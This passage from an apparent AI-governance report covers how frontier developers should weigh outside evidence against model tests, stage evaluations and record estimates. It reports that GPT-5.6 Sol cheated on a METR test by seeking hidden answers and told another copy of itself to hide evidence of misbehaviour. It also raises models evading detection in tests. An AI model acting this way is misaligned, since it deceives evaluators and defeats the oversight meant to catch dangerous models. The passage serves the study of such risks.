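A more basic weakness of checking scores against the trend is that if a model really did jump far ahead, evaluators who trusted the trend would be inclined to dismiss the correct result as an error. Forecasts of test results have often been too low, so this is a real possibility. Evaluators should therefore repeat a test that gives a surprising score, with the bugs fixed and the rules stated more clearly. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a repeat might also show how much of the cheating came from the set-up.

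The test failed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capability, but it did reveal a propensity to cheat. No compute forecast or review of rivals' scores could have shown how the model would try to obtain hidden answers. A developer that treated the cheating only as a problem with the data would lose the test's most useful result.

Good behaviour in tests can also be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR argues that evaluators can't rule out such evasion with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's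 internal systems. Records of how earlier models behaved in daily use can help evaluators decide how suspicious to be of a clean result.

### Starting cheap and testing deeper

Since both kinds of evidence can fail, a developer has to decide how much of each to collect. Under the European Commission's December draft, signatories could start with methods that need few resources, such as literature reviews or open benchmarks, and follow up with more thorough work, such as tests of the model as an agent or trials of how much it helps people. The depth would be proportional to the risk tier and to the uncertainty about how much risk the model adds.

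The main reason to screen cases before evaluating them thoroughly is to save time. Under the final Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of model evaluation. Suppose developers have to examine 100 combinations of a model and a risk, of which 10 are dangerous. A quick first stage flags eight of the 10 dangerous cases and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. At 20 days each, thorough evaluation of the 26 flagged cases takes 520 business days, compared with 2,000 for all 100, but the two dangerous cases that weren't flagged get no thorough evaluation.

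A staged evaluation that uses only outside evidence in its first stage will tend to miss the cases that such evidence is worst at predicting, such as a model of ordinary capability with bad propensities or weak safeguards. Vanschoren recommends a similar system, in which only models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses get the most costly safety tests. Including models meant for high-risk uses helps, but Vanschoren also warns that less capable models can have dangerous tendencies, and those in neither group would not get these tests.

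The staged approach is sensible on two conditions. First, every model should get at least short tests of its own propensities and safeguards, however reassuring the outside evidence is. Second, risks that nobody has studied should get more testing than those already studied, in line with the draft's emphasis on uncertainty. The draft allowed for the first condition, since open benchmarks test the model, but it didn't require them to cover propensities.

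The final Code keeps some of the staged approach, since the results of light evaluations during development can lead to a deeper assessment. A literature review alone isn't enough to rule out a risk that the developer has identified, but a risk the developer hasn't identified can still go untested.

### What to record

A developer can combine outside evidence with tests properly only if it records where each estimate came from and what it covers. The table shows two possible entries for the blackout pathway, one for outside evidence and one for a model test. The thresholds in the last row are invented.

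| Field | Attacks on published fixes | Working without help |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Epoch AI, *Open-weight models* | METR, with review by OpenAI |
| Date | October 2026 | 26 June 2026 |
| Models covered | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Pathway step | The gang breaks in before the repair | The model carries out a long attack with little help |
| Finding | Working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per browser release | A time horizon from 11 to over 270 hours |
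| Uncertainty | One model and one browser; control software may be harder to attack | No robust estimate; the result depends on how evaluators score cheating |
| Dependence | Other estimates of the open-weight delay also use GLM-5.3 | The overall judgement uses METR's earlier trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores |
| Would change the decision | The same attack fails in nine of ten attempts on control software | A repeat without the exploitable bugs gives more than 40 hours |

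Neither entry in the row on models covered is about the developer's own next model, so it is a mistake, and a common one, to apply either to that model without justifying the inference. The date also matters because the models in a study may already be old when it is published. When somebody corrects a shared dataset, the developer can use the dependence row to find every estimate that needs revision.

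Developers are most likely to leave out the last row, because it commits them to act on bad news. It works best if they fill it in before they see the next result. The row also fits well with the European Commission's final text, in which Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report. Other people can check a condition such as "An open-weight model completes the full attack in three of ten attempts", whereas "New evidence of increased risk" would be too vague, since the developer could always dispute whether the evidence was strong enough.

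Ziosi and colleagues add that a risk register, an organisation's list of identified risks, should also document the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods and any later changes. For outside evidence, this should include the sources the developer considered and rejected. The developer should also keep old estimates in the record when new ones replace them. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for the accuracy of similar past assessments, and a developer can't work out that accuracy if it has overwritten its old estimates.
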